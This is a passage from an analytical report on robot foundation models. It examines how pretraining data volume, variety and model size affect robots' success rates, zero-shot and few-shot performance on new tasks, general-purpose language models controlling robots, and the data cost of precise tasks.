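In July 2026, the electronics company Xiaomi published a test that was more informative because it reported success rates for several amounts of pretraining data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers with cameras. Limited computing power restricted the scaling experiments to about 20,000 of those hours, so the results don't extend to the amount of data used for the finished model. The team pretrained a 5-billion-parameter network on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of this subset, then trained each version further on the same robot data. The robots then had to put away shoes, pack bags, organise tables and tidy sofas. Their training had included these tasks, but in other rooms and with other objects.

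Without pretraining on movements, the robots succeeded 26% of the time. Their success rate rose to 53% with 2,500 hours of movement data and 75% with 20,000 hours. The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points, while the next 17,500 added 22. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added 6. Xiaomi sees "no sign of saturation" in these figures. Success was still rising, but each additional point required much more data than before.

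Larger models helped too. With all 20,000 hours of data, the success rate rose from 61% for the smallest model, which had roughly 2 billion parameters, to 75% at 5 billion and 79% at 10 billion. On sofa tidying, going from 5 billion to 10 billion made no real difference, with scores of 80% and 77%. Increasing model size also lowered the prediction error less than adding data did, and Xiaomi concludes that a few billion parameters may be enough for a dataset of this size. Generalist's stalled model was smaller than any that Xiaomi tested and had more than ten times as much data to learn from, so it doesn't contradict this conclusion.

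Zheng and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a similar experiment with video from head-mounted cameras worn by people at work. Software estimated the positions of the wearer's wrists and fingers in each frame and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 controllable joints. The team pretrained models on different amounts of this video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, then fine-tuned each one on the same robot demonstrations, 20 for rolling up a shirt and 100 for each of the other tasks. The other tasks, all difficult, were separating one card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe.

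Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. This score gives partial credit, so it is not a success rate. In the bottle task, for example, a robot that grasps the bottle and turns the cap three times gets 0.6 even if the cap never comes off.

The benefit depended heavily on what the software extracted from the video. When the team kept only the wrist movements and discarded the finger movements, the robot did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too soon. Models trained on only 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video overfitted. They began to memorise their training data, and their error on new recordings stopped falling or rose again. Xiaomi saw the same overfitting with its two smallest datasets.

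Zheng and colleagues fit their prediction errors with a log-linear formula, L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D. Every doubling of the data subtracts the same amount from the error, rather than the same percentage as in a power law. The paper defines D as hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range they tested.

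The log-linear formula fits the five data points almost perfectly, but so would others. On the same reading of the units, a power law through the two end points would stay within 3% of it between them. At a million hours, however, the log-linear law predicts an error of 0.0033, while the power law predicts 0.0081, about two and a half times as much. The log-linear law would also reach zero error at around three million hours, so it must fail before then. *Motus2* (2026) reports the same log-linear pattern for video filmed with two lenses, which makes the finding more credible. But its largest dataset was also 20,000 hours, and this experiment measured only prediction error.

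NVIDIA's own summary of *EgoScale* (2026) calls human video "a predictable supervision source". That seems fair between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video. Zheng and colleagues also see no evidence of diminishing returns, which is true only per doubling of the data. Each doubling added nearly 0.1 to average task completion, but the first took 1,000 more hours of video and the last took 10,000.

### Variety against volume

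In these experiments, the amount of data and its variety increased together, because a larger sample from a varied collection also contains more kitchens, objects and people. The video behind EgoScale covers 9,869 scenes, or about two hours per scene. Recording all 20,000 hours in a single kitchen probably wouldn't produce the same curve, given how quickly extra demonstrations stopped helping in the ICLR study.

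A rule from survey statistics shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a team makes n recordings, m in each place, and recordings from the same place have correlation ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical). For estimating an average, they are worth only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent recordings. If ρ is 0.1, 10,000 recordings from 10 kitchens are worth about 99 independent ones, while 10,000 from 1,000 kitchens are worth about 5,260.

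Training a network is more complicated than estimating an average, and 0.1 is a guess, but the same reasoning applies. As with Ambi's parcels, one more recording from a familiar kitchen adds little. Training on it is much like repeating an old recording, which encourages the network to memorise. Hours of video can also overstate how much robot activity was recorded. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) report that the 23 public datasets they combined at Meta hold 15,022 hours of video but only 6,692 hours of robot activity, because several cameras often filmed the same movement.

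Generalist also says that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence for this is weak. It compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers, and the best and worst differed by less than 5% in prediction error. It doesn't report how large or varied each dataset was. In one case, combining two kinds of data from the same supplier gave a higher error than either kind alone.

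Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful comparison, which they presented at the robotics conference RSS in 2026. Lin, Arora and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, kept the core robot dataset fixed at 523 hours and 403 tasks and varied what they added to it:

- general images with text
- written descriptions of the robot's movements
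- recordings from other types of robot
- videos of people
- robot movements compressed into discrete codes, which a network can learn to predict like words

The researchers trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. They also tested the results for statistical significance, which is rare in this field.

Most of the additions, including images with text, written descriptions and recordings from other robots, improved results when the lighting or camera changed, when the task was new, and when people phrased instructions differently. Combining the useful sources worked best. The final model succeeded at 72.6% of attempts at new simulated tasks, which Lin and colleagues report as a 36.4% improvement over a policy trained on robot data alone. These tasks were new combinations or skills, but the objects and surroundings were familiar, so the result is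 weaker evidence of how the robot would do in an unfamiliar workplace.

None of the additions made a statistically significant difference on the 13 tasks already in the training data. A company that wants a robot for one well-recorded job may therefore gain little from broad data.

The discrete codes brought no significant benefit, and one version made the robots worse at new tasks. Codes derived from human video at first seemed to help with new tasks, but Lin and colleagues suspected the extra training time was responsible. When they added the same video stage to a policy that already had plenty of robot data and training, the benefit disappeared. The codes did help when robot data was scarce, but the advantage faded as the researchers added more.

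EgoScale's much better results with human video don't necessarily conflict with this. Zheng and colleagues extracted finger movements explicitly, and their robot had at most 100 demonstrations per task. Lin and colleagues also found video useful under these conditions. But some of the gains in scaling experiments might shrink if robot data were plentiful. The Toyota study did not vary the size of the network, so it doesn't settle Levine's worry that substitutes lose value as networks grow.

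### Lower error and better robots

Most scaling curves plot prediction error, although a model with lower error can still perform worse at the task. Researchers use prediction error because a computer can score thousands of recordings without a robot, whereas each trial on a real robot takes time and usually requires a person to reset the scene.

Suppose a cup stands in the robot's way. Half of the demonstrators moved around it on the left, at position −1, and the other half on the right, at +1. A model that always predicts the average, 0, knocks over the cup and has a squared error of 1 every time. A model that always goes left avoids the cup, but its squared error is 0 for half of the recordings and 4 for the other half, which averages 2, twice the error of the model that hits the cup.

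The way error is measured can make this problem worse. To compute their prediction error, Zheng and colleagues drew 16 possible movements from the model at each moment, averaged them and compared the average with what the person did. This rewards a model for getting the average right, even if the average would be a bad movement. Generalist also reports reverse KL divergence, a rough measure of whether the model's movements resemble something a person actually did. The two measures can rank datasets differently. On tasks from real workplaces, the dataset with the highest squared error of the eight datasets had the best result on reverse KL divergence.

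Mistakes can also accumulate even when the average error is low, as in box folding. If a robot slips at each step with probability ε and can't recover, a slip at step t ruins the remaining T − t steps, so the expected loss over the whole task is about εT²/2 steps. With a slip rate of one in a thousand, the robot loses 5 steps on average in a 100-step task and nearly 20 in a 200-step task. A robot that recovers immediately would lose only 0.1 and 0.2. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains that the worst-case loss for a policy that only copies demonstrations grows with T². The loss can grow in proportion to T instead if an expert also corrects the robot in situations it gets itself into and if its mistakes are recoverable.

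Error on recorded demonstrations is at best a rough guide to ε and a poor guide to recovery. Still, the available evidence suggests that success usually rises as error falls. Zheng and colleagues found that the two tracked each other closely across their five dataset sizes, and at Xiaomi the models with lower errors also did better on real robots. But both improve with more data, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. The evidence would be more convincing if prediction error could predict which of two models trained with different methods performs better.

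### Where the link broke down

The most extensive test of the link between error and success is RoboJEPA, which Meta researchers released in October 2026. Unlike the other models, which output movements directly, RoboJEPA is a world model, a network that predicts how the camera's view will change if the robot makes a given movement. The robot receives a picture of the desired result, and software searches for a sequence of movements that the model predicts will produce it. Zholus and colleagues trained versions with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and ran more than 50,000 test episodes.

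Their scaling law relates the error to C, the total amount of computation used in training:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the floor, A sets the scale, and the exponent starts from α and changes with C at a rate set by γ. The team fitted the law to models with up to 2 billion parameters and then used it to predict the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion. On recordings from a real robot, its predictions were off by 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for a power law with a fixed exponent. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because the team fitted the curve without using results from the larger models.

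The floor, the error that would remain with unlimited computation, is much less certain than the fit. For simulated kitchens, it is 0.075 under the fixed-exponent law and 0.171 under the preferred law. Zholus and colleagues think their models are already close to the limit of what their data allows, since training went over the same fixed collection several times. They expect further progress to depend on larger and more varied collections of robot data.

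For simple movements in simulation, such as reaching a position, more computation led to better results, as expected. But when the robot had to reach around a large kitchen appliance, this pattern nearly disappeared, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. For example, the 300-million-parameter model beat the billion-parameter one. All of these models followed the scaling law for prediction error, so anyone choosing by that error alone would have picked a model that performed worse on this task.

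The researchers traced the problem to how they had trained the models. During training, the models had built on their own predictions for only two steps, but planning a path around an obstacle requires many more. The researchers increased this to ten steps in the final phase of training and also used sharper images, after which larger models again did better. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment can't separate their effects.

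On a real robot arm, larger models generally did better, although none was close to reliable. Success rose from 60% with the 4-billion-parameter model to 67% with the 8-billion-parameter model at grasping, from 30% to 50% at lifting an object, and from 21% to 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere. These are basic movements, much simpler than the folding and packing in other companies' tests.

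### What smooth curves imply about sudden progress

A robot's abilities can change suddenly even when its model's prediction error falls smoothly. In RoboJEPA's hardest simulated test, the robot had to push an object towards a target, and any movement in the right direction counted as a success. The models began to succeed only once training reached about 10^22 arithmetic operations, although their prediction errors had been falling gradually all along.

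Simple arithmetic can produce jumps like this. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, the robot must get every one right, and each new model halves the chance of failure per step:

| Failure rate per step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 1.25% | 78% |

The error rate per step halves with each generation, but someone watching the robot would see it go from almost always failing to usually succeeding within four generations. Each halving could require four times as much data or a thousand times as much, depending on the scaling exponent. Getting from a 78% success rate to the reliability a factory needs would take several more halvings.

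A scaling leap requires robots to become capable of many different jobs at about the same time, not just one. In RoboJEPA's simulated tests, abilities appeared at different levels of training computation. The robot began to control its arm at around 10^20 operations, to move while holding an object at 3 × 10^20, to get around obstacles at 10^21, and to push objects at 10^22. These four elementary abilities were spread over a hundredfold range of computation. If developers increased training computation tenfold every year, they would take two years to cross that range. At fourfold a year, they would take more than three.

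Real jobs differ far more than these four exercises, which suggests that their thresholds would be more spread out. But the exercises build on each other, since a robot that can't control its arm can't push anything, and the thresholds for jobs of similar difficulty might be closer together. Nobody has published such thresholds for a broad set of commercial tasks.

Progress could also speed up for reasons that scaling curves don't measure. When Zholus and colleagues changed the final phase of training, models that had been stuck behind an obstacle could get around it, even though the robot data and network sizes stayed the same. If a change of method helped with many jobs at once, it could cause a leap that researchers had not forecast from earlier curves.

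## Tests on new tasks: what pretrained robot models can do with little or no task data

In most of the scaling experiments, robots attempted tasks covered in their training, but in different rooms or with different objects. Almost every packing line and kitchen contains something the training data lacks, so scaling will lead to a sudden leap across many jobs only if a general model can cope without new recordings for each job.

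Roboticists call a test zero-shot when the model had no training data for whatever is new in the test. The new element could be a mug, a kitchen, a robot's body or an entire job, and a robot that can pick up an unfamiliar mug may be unable to do an unfamiliar job. Developers also decide for themselves what counts as new, so two "unseen" tasks can differ widely in difficulty.

### New objects and unusual instructions

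Google's RT-2 passed the easiest kind of test in 2023. It moved a can to Taylor Swift's photograph, a new destination, by picking it up and setting it down with movements it had already learned. Web data had widened what the robot could recognise without teaching it new movements. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. A year earlier, Google's SayCan had used a language model only to plan. To clean up a spill, the model would list steps such as fetching a rag, and other software turned each step into movements. RT-2 handled both planning and movement in one network, but its new abilities were still mostly in planning.

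Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, handles more unusual requests. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) compared the model with the company's older ones. All of them could follow "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did significantly better with "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". The team also told the models to put dishes in the bin, although robots in the training data always put rubbish there and dishes in a tub. A model that has only memorised the training data will tidy up as usual whatever the instruction. The older models struggled with this test, and π0.7 followed the instructions much more often.

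The network itself is small, at 5 billion parameters. Its predecessors received a short description of the task. π0.7 can take a much longer prompt:

- the next small step, such as "open the fridge door", from a second network or a person
- pictures of what the robot's cameras should see once the step has succeeded, which an image generator redraws every four seconds or when the step changes
- labels for speed, quality and mistakes, which the engineers set to fast, 5 out of 5 and none

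The labels let Physical Intelligence train on recordings that developers usually throw away, including failures. Annotators scored each attempt from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, so the network learned to distinguish clumsy movements from good ones and could produce good ones on request. To test this on laundry, the team trained eight models, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of its recordings and on all of them. The models trained with labels kept improving as the team added worse recordings, while those trained without labels could get worse. This matters for the price of robot data because failed attempts become useful for training.

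### New places

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, with 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying things away and wiping up spills. It followed far more of the instructions than the two previous models did. Xiaomi's robots also did reasonably well in unfamiliar rooms, in the experiments described earlier. So an unfamiliar room alone no longer makes the better models fail, at least on the kinds of household chores they have practised.

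But new places can also differ in ways that are barely visible on camera. Fauna Robotics had a robot that could walk on almost every surface but failed on one very high-friction carpet, so the team bought a pile of carpets to train it on. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, which tells this story, says nearly every robot start-up has a similar one. Testing in six rooms is unlikely to reveal many of these problems.

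### New robots

Changing the robot is harder, because the same job may call for different movements. Most of Physical Intelligence's laundry recordings came from a small two-armed robot. The team also had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. It had no laundry recordings from those arms. On the small robot, operators often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the bigger arms better.

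Ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by teleoperation. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience but had never folded a shirt with these arms. Each made three attempts without practice. Ai and colleagues report that the operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and π0.7 in 80%. With partial progress counted, the operators scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%.

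The match is only approximate, because thirty human attempts leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The operators would presumably also have improved with an afternoon's practice, which the comparison excludes by design. The model's training data included the same UR5e arms packing a bag into a backpack and organising plastic containers, so what was new was the pairing of this robot with this task.

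However, the two camps' disagreement is about such pairings. A developer with ten types of robot and a hundred tasks would have to record 1,000 pairs if nothing carried over between robots, but only a hundred if everything did, because it could record each task on just one robot. The shirt result is good evidence that developers can skip some of the other 900. That would also let people record demonstrations on cheap, light arms instead of heavy industrial ones, which are harder to steer.

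### New tasks

π0.7 could do some short tasks for which Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. To find out where this ability came from, the team retrained the model without the most varied fifth of its robot data, and again without a random fifth. Losing the random fifth did much less damage. Both versions had the same amount of data, so this is cleaner evidence for the value of variety than the experiments in which variety and volume grew together.

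At first, the robot could not do longer tasks on its own. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer takes several stages and up to five minutes, and Ai and colleagues write that simply asking the robot to do it "would not work". A person had to coach it aloud with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". With coaching, it could load and unload the fryer and toast a bagel far better than the older models, which mostly couldn't follow the instructions. The team then trained the planning network on the coach's instructions, after which the robot did five such tasks by itself about as well as it had with a live coach.

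Nobody had to steer the arms during this process. Talking a robot through a job is much cheaper than teleoperation and takes less skill, but it only works if the robot can already carry out each step.

π0.7's success rate was often above 90% on familiar tasks, and 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of robot and task.

#### Whether the new tasks were really new

Ai and colleagues largely concede that the training data probably contained something close to these tasks. They did not deliberately collect data for the new tasks, but their dataset is so large that related movements may be in it under other labels or as incidental parts of other jobs. Similar kitchen appliances did appear in videos of people and in outside datasets. The researchers respond that recombining familiar pieces is the essence of compositional generalization, the ability to combine separately learned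 skills to do something new. The overlap also makes little difference to the user, since the robot does the job without anyone collecting data for it.

If the robot succeeds by remixing what it learned in training, it can still be useful in the kitchen, but a forecast of how robots will spread depends on how many real jobs are close to the training data. Physical Intelligence's dataset includes a lot of kitchen and laundry work. A robot's success with an air fryer after practising on fridges and microwaves is weak evidence that it could wire a fuse box.

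### What an hour of robot data adds

A packing line can't use a robot that fails one time in four. In April 2026 Generalist published results for GEN-1 on three tasks, each with about an hour of robot data:

| Task | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | Pretrained GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
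| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The bottom row matches the averages that Generalist advertises, so the 99% covers only three tasks. Generalist admits that some of the other tasks it tried fell short of 99%, but doesn't say how many tasks it tried. It also admits that some jobs would need even higher success rates or speeds to be useful.

Pretraining also contributed more to the gains on boxes than on phones. The pretrained GEN-0 accounts for 68 of the 86 points gained on boxes, but only 20 of the 57 gained on phones. The rest of the phone gain came with GEN-1's mix of methods, which suggests that pretraining alone may not make every new task easy to learn.

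Skild AI, Generalist's rival, estimates that fine-tuning takes much more data. According to Skild's *Introducing S1*, a moderately complex task requires tens to hundreds of hours of recordings made under the conditions in which the robot will work. Skild also cites a 2026 study, co-written by its chief executive, in which models without any pretraining matched the best pretrained ones once they had enough data for the task. By that account, pretraining reduces the amount of data needed but doesn't raise the highest success rate a robot can reach. Generalist's figures don't contradict this, because they are for only an hour of data, and a network without pretraining might catch up after a hundred hours. But Skild was launching a product meant to replace fine-tuning, so it had a reason to make fine-tuning look burdensome.

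Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model performed several demanding tasks well without being fine-tuned for each. It made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes about as well as separate models that the company had trained for each job with reinforcement learning, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour. It also came close to other specialized models at making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out.

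π0.7 still depended on specialist models, because its training data included recordings of their attempts. When the team left out all recordings of robots working autonomously, the model did significantly worse. Someone had to train an espresso specialist before the general model could make espresso that well. This is close to the cycle that Skild proposed, in which work on individual jobs contributes to a shared model. The resulting model saves a company from maintaining a separate network for every job, but it doesn't show that the company could have built the first good espresso robot with little work on that task.

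### Learning from a single demonstration

Unlike fine-tuning, in-context learning doesn't change the numbers inside a network. The user puts an example into the model's input, and the model infers what to do from it, much as a chatbot can imitate a writing style after reading one page of it. Many earlier robots had done this with restricted sets of tasks. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024), for instance, describes a robot arm that performed new tasks after receiving recordings of them as input, but the researchers had designed the dataset and training method to encourage in-context learning.

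Generalist says that it did nothing of the kind for GEN-1.5, its August 2026 model. The model takes in the last 30 seconds of camera images and movements. Engineers insert a recording of a person doing the task with handheld grippers into this input, and the robot then attempts the task. Generalist isn't sure why this works. One of its guesses is that people repeat movements as they work, so a network trained to predict the next movement learns to recognize a repeated pattern and continue it.

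The tasks were short, such as opening a zip, twisting the lid off a jar or taking money out of a wallet. A single demonstration gave an average success rate of 59%. About 50 demonstrations per task, or five minutes of data, and ten small training updates raised the average to 83%. Those updates changed the network's weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist takes this to mean that the model already had most of the knowledge and needed only a little training to use it. That is plausible, though small changes across billions of weights can also alter a network's behaviour substantially.

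The more surprising results involve combining learned skills in new ways. When engineers gave the robot two separate recordings, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence and added the movements in between, which were in neither recording. Another version had learned from five minutes of data to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. It swept with a banana when given one instead of the brush, and when given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl.

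Generalist searched descriptions of almost 1.9 million scenes in its training data and found nothing much like the dustpan trick. The search compared words, so it could have missed a similar movement under a different description, which is the problem that Ai and colleagues described. The company also chose which improvisations to show. When it launched GEN-1, Generalist acknowledged that a model that can improvise can also do so when the customer doesn't want it to.

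#### Longer tasks from one video

Skild's S1, also from August 2026, attempts tasks of up to ten minutes after seeing one video of a person doing the task. To train it for this, Skild specified each training task only through a demonstration, which could come from a different scene, viewpoint or body. The new tasks included potting a plant, making pour-over coffee and cooking a pancake. The robot began potting the plant 11 minutes after the team started recording the demonstration.

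To measure the benefit of demonstrations, Skild AI trained two kinds of model with the same data and computing power. One received a demonstration of the task and the other received written instructions. After 100,000 hours of pretraining data, the model with demonstrations succeeded on 66% of attempts at new tasks, compared with 9% for the model with written instructions. With 1,000 hours, and on familiar tasks, the model with written instructions did better, by 53% to 43%. The advantage of demonstrations appeared only with scale, and a developer extrapolating from results with written instructions would have missed it.

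But the 66% is the success rate for each step, and people corrected each failure so that the test could continue. A robot that gets each step right 66% of the time, without retrying, would complete ten steps in a row less than 2% of the time. S1 often retries, so its real chance is higher, but Skild doesn't say how often it finishes a new ten-minute task without help.

Skild's 9% is also hard to reconcile with Physical Intelligence's 60% to 80% on unseen tasks, since π0.7 takes written instructions too. Differences between the tests probably explain the gap. π0.7 had help from generated pictures or a coach on some tasks, while Skild chose long tasks that are hard to describe in words. One company may also define "unseen" more strictly than the other. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the two models.

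### General-purpose models at the controls

Wang Xingxing's guess that a leap could come from a general-purpose language model has recently started to look more plausible. In July 2026 Anthropic tested such models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Understanding Robots reports that the best succeeded 5.5% of the time, against 86% for a specialised VLA. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted mainly for operating computers. When the independent testing group Robocurve had the model control a robot directly to put a block into a bowl, it succeeded 95% of the time, up from 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

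Nvidia researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, without fine-tuning it on any robot data. It succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the public leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The 51.0% comes from a separate run. Of the specialised models Nvidia tested itself, the best scored 36.8%, and Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 scored 28.0%. OpenAI has since disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into its general model and product groups, on the grounds that general models can now control robots.

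This result counts against the view that each task needs its own data, but the method is slow and expensive to run. The configuration that scored 74.8% used about 31 million tokens and cost $36.40 per success. A simpler configuration scored 66.3% and cost $1.96 per success, but took an average of 18.6 seconds to decide on each action, compared with milliseconds for the specialised models. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds finishes 300 an hour. If the simpler configuration could work that fast, the model alone would cost nearly $600 an hour at $1.96 per box.

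#### Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen

Researchers at Stanford and Caltech used Astra in a system called HomeBody, which controls a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a trial in which the robot explored a kitchen it had never seen, with Astra choosing where to look, and the system built a simulated copy of the room to use as its memory. The robot then gathered bags of coffee on the kitchen island and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In a second task, a person asked for forgotten medication without saying where it was. The system found the right drawer by searching its stored images, and the robot opened it and handed over the tablets.

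No one had collected training data in that kitchen, but the movements came from five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening drawers. Astra chose which skill to use and where, and ordinary software on a gaming laptop calculated the arm's movements. In effect, HomeBody divides the work the same way SayCan did in 2022, but with a far better planner.

The team has shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, so it is too early to give a success rate. The researchers list as problems the long pauses while Astra computes, overheating finger motors, and the cost of building the simulated room. Parts of the drawer video run at 14 times normal speed.

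A later test on a simulated G1 suggests how much those five skills contributed. In November 2026 the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose models write their own code to direct the robot through ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept it upright. Each model got five practice runs per task before being tested with new layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. The usual problem was grasping. When the robot did get a box onto a shelf, it had squeezed the box between its palms.

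Models still improved quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 on this test, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0, including credit for unfinished tasks. But these models can already plan well enough to clear a kitchen, and they mainly lack the dexterity that Generalist and Physical Intelligence are paying people to demonstrate.

### Independent comparisons

Understanding Robots found almost no independent evaluation of the top American robot models. The public knows GEN-1.5 and S1 through blog posts and videos. The main exception is π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released for anyone to use in 2025. It scored only 28.0% on RoboLab-120, though that test is somewhat unfair to a model trained on real camera images because its simulated scenes look different. π0.7 also did much better than π0.5 in Physical Intelligence's own tests.

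Testing on real robots is slow. The start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. Most robot benchmarks therefore cover tens of tasks, while a benchmark for language models might have hundreds or thousands, and the choice of tasks can determine which robot model scores highest.

Astra briefly came first on RoboDojo, an academic benchmark with 42 simulated tasks. It did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and badly on precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The reverse was true of the specialised models, so one of them might have won if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks. RoboDojo now lists the two kinds of system separately on its leaderboard.

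*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) had evaluators at seven academic institutions compare robot policies in pairs. The evaluators all used the same type of robot but could choose different tasks and scenes. More than 600 comparisons of seven general policies produced a more accurate ranking than conventional tests at a single site. This kind of test deserves more weight than a company's own because it is harder for a developer to prepare for tasks that strangers will choose later.

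RoboArena has limits, too. Its seven policies form 21 pairs, so each pair was compared only about 29 times on average. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top policy is any good, since a robot that succeeds 20% of the time will usually beat one that succeeds 10% of the time. The network isn't fully separate from the industry either, as Karl Pertsch is also an author of π0.7. RoboArena mainly offers a method, which would be very informative if Generalist and Skild submitted their current models.

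### The cost of one more task

The results so far show what different amounts of new data can buy, although the tasks and scoring differ too much for a ranking:

| Model | New data for the task | Success | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | None, or spoken coaching | 60–80% | Unseen tasks and robot-task pairings |
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 59% | Ten short tasks |
| GEN-1.5 | Five minutes | 83% | The same ten tasks |
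| S1 | One video | 66% | Single steps, with people fixing failures |
| Skild's model with written instructions | 2,000 demonstrations | 86% | Single steps, after fine-tuning |
| GEN-1 | About an hour of robot data | 99% | Three tasks that Generalist chose |

Pretrained robot models can now make a first, unreliable attempt at a new task with very little task data. Skild estimates that its single video is worth roughly 380 demonstrations, because its other model needed that many to reach 66%. If each demonstration takes two minutes, the video replaces almost 13 hours of teleoperation. The strict application-by-application view, in which every job requires full data collection, no longer fits the evidence.

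Developers are also getting robots to do new tasks faster than some experienced people expected. Benjie Holson, the roboticist whom Brooks quoted on towel folding, published a set of household challenges for robots and thought the hardest might take a year to a year and a half. He told Scientific American that robots had completed almost all of them within three months, and he has since set harder ones. Teams can collect data for the specific tasks on a published list, so this is better evidence of how quickly developers can add a chosen task than of how well robots handle unexpected ones.

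Making a robot reliable at a new task can still take a lot of data, and estimates of how much vary widely. In Skild's test, going from 66% to 86% took up to 2,000 demonstrations, or about 67 hours at two minutes each, and the robot would still have failed one step in seven. Generalist reports 99% after one hour of data. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since folding one kind of box is much more uniform than potting a plant, and part from GEN-1's other training methods. Until the companies test their models on the same jobs, the data needed for a reliable new task could be anywhere from an hour's worth to several weeks' worth.

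General-purpose models such as Astra need little or no data for a new task, but every attempt costs money. That makes them suitable for a job that comes up twice a year but too expensive for a packing line. But the running cost can fall quickly. Robocurve changed the software between Astra and a pair of arms so that the model could send several commands at once and adjust their speed. Laurente-Ticong reports that, with no change to the model, the time to stand three bottles upright fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the processing cost per attempt fell from $164 to about $13. The success rate rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten.

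None of these figures includes the engineering and validation that a customer would need. Skild's plant test took 11 minutes from the start of recording to the robot's first movement, in an office, with the company's own staff watching. A customer would also need to know how often the pot falls.

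## Precision, reliability and the cost of validating each task

How often a robot fails depends partly on how much room for error the job leaves. A plant can sit a centimetre off centre in its pot, but a plug that is a millimetre out may not go into its socket. The experiments described so far mostly tested whether a model copes with new objects, rooms and tasks. A factory that runs one job all year needs a robot that does it precisely and almost never fails, and a good score on new tasks is weak evidence that a robot can do this.

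### The price of precision

*The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more training data a robot needs as a task requires more precision. The team used a simulated robot and three tasks: pushing a square peg into a square hole, stacking two slender blocks, and rolling a ball through a target. They made each task harder in steps, for example by narrowing the gap between peg and hole from 10 mm to 4 mm, and trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations at each setting. They did more than 100 training runs, all with the same imitation-learning method.

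For a given gap, the failure rate fell in proportion to N^(−β), where N is the number of demonstrations. The exponent β was 0.72 for a 10 mm gap and 0.19 for a 4 mm gap, so halving the failure rate takes about 2.6 times as much data at 10 mm and about 38 times as much at 4 mm.

A second formula gives the number of demonstrations a policy needs to reach a chosen success rate:

log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

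- P is the precision the task demands, here the gap in millimetres. A smaller P means a harder task.
- c is the limit precision. As P shrinks towards c, the required data grows without bound.
- m sets how steeply the requirement rises near the limit. It is larger for higher success rates.
- n sets how much data the robot needs when there is plenty of room.

For 90% success at inserting the peg, the fitted values are m = 28.62, c = 2.35 mm and n = 7.42. (The paper's two sets of fitted numbers agree only if the logarithms are to base 2.) Putting in different gaps gives:

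| Gap between peg and hole | Demonstrations for 90% success | Data needed to halve the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | about 2,300 | 2.6 times as much |
| 7 mm | about 12,000 | 3.3 times as much |
| 5 mm | about 300,000 | 7.2 times as much |
| 4 mm | about 29 million | 38 times as much |

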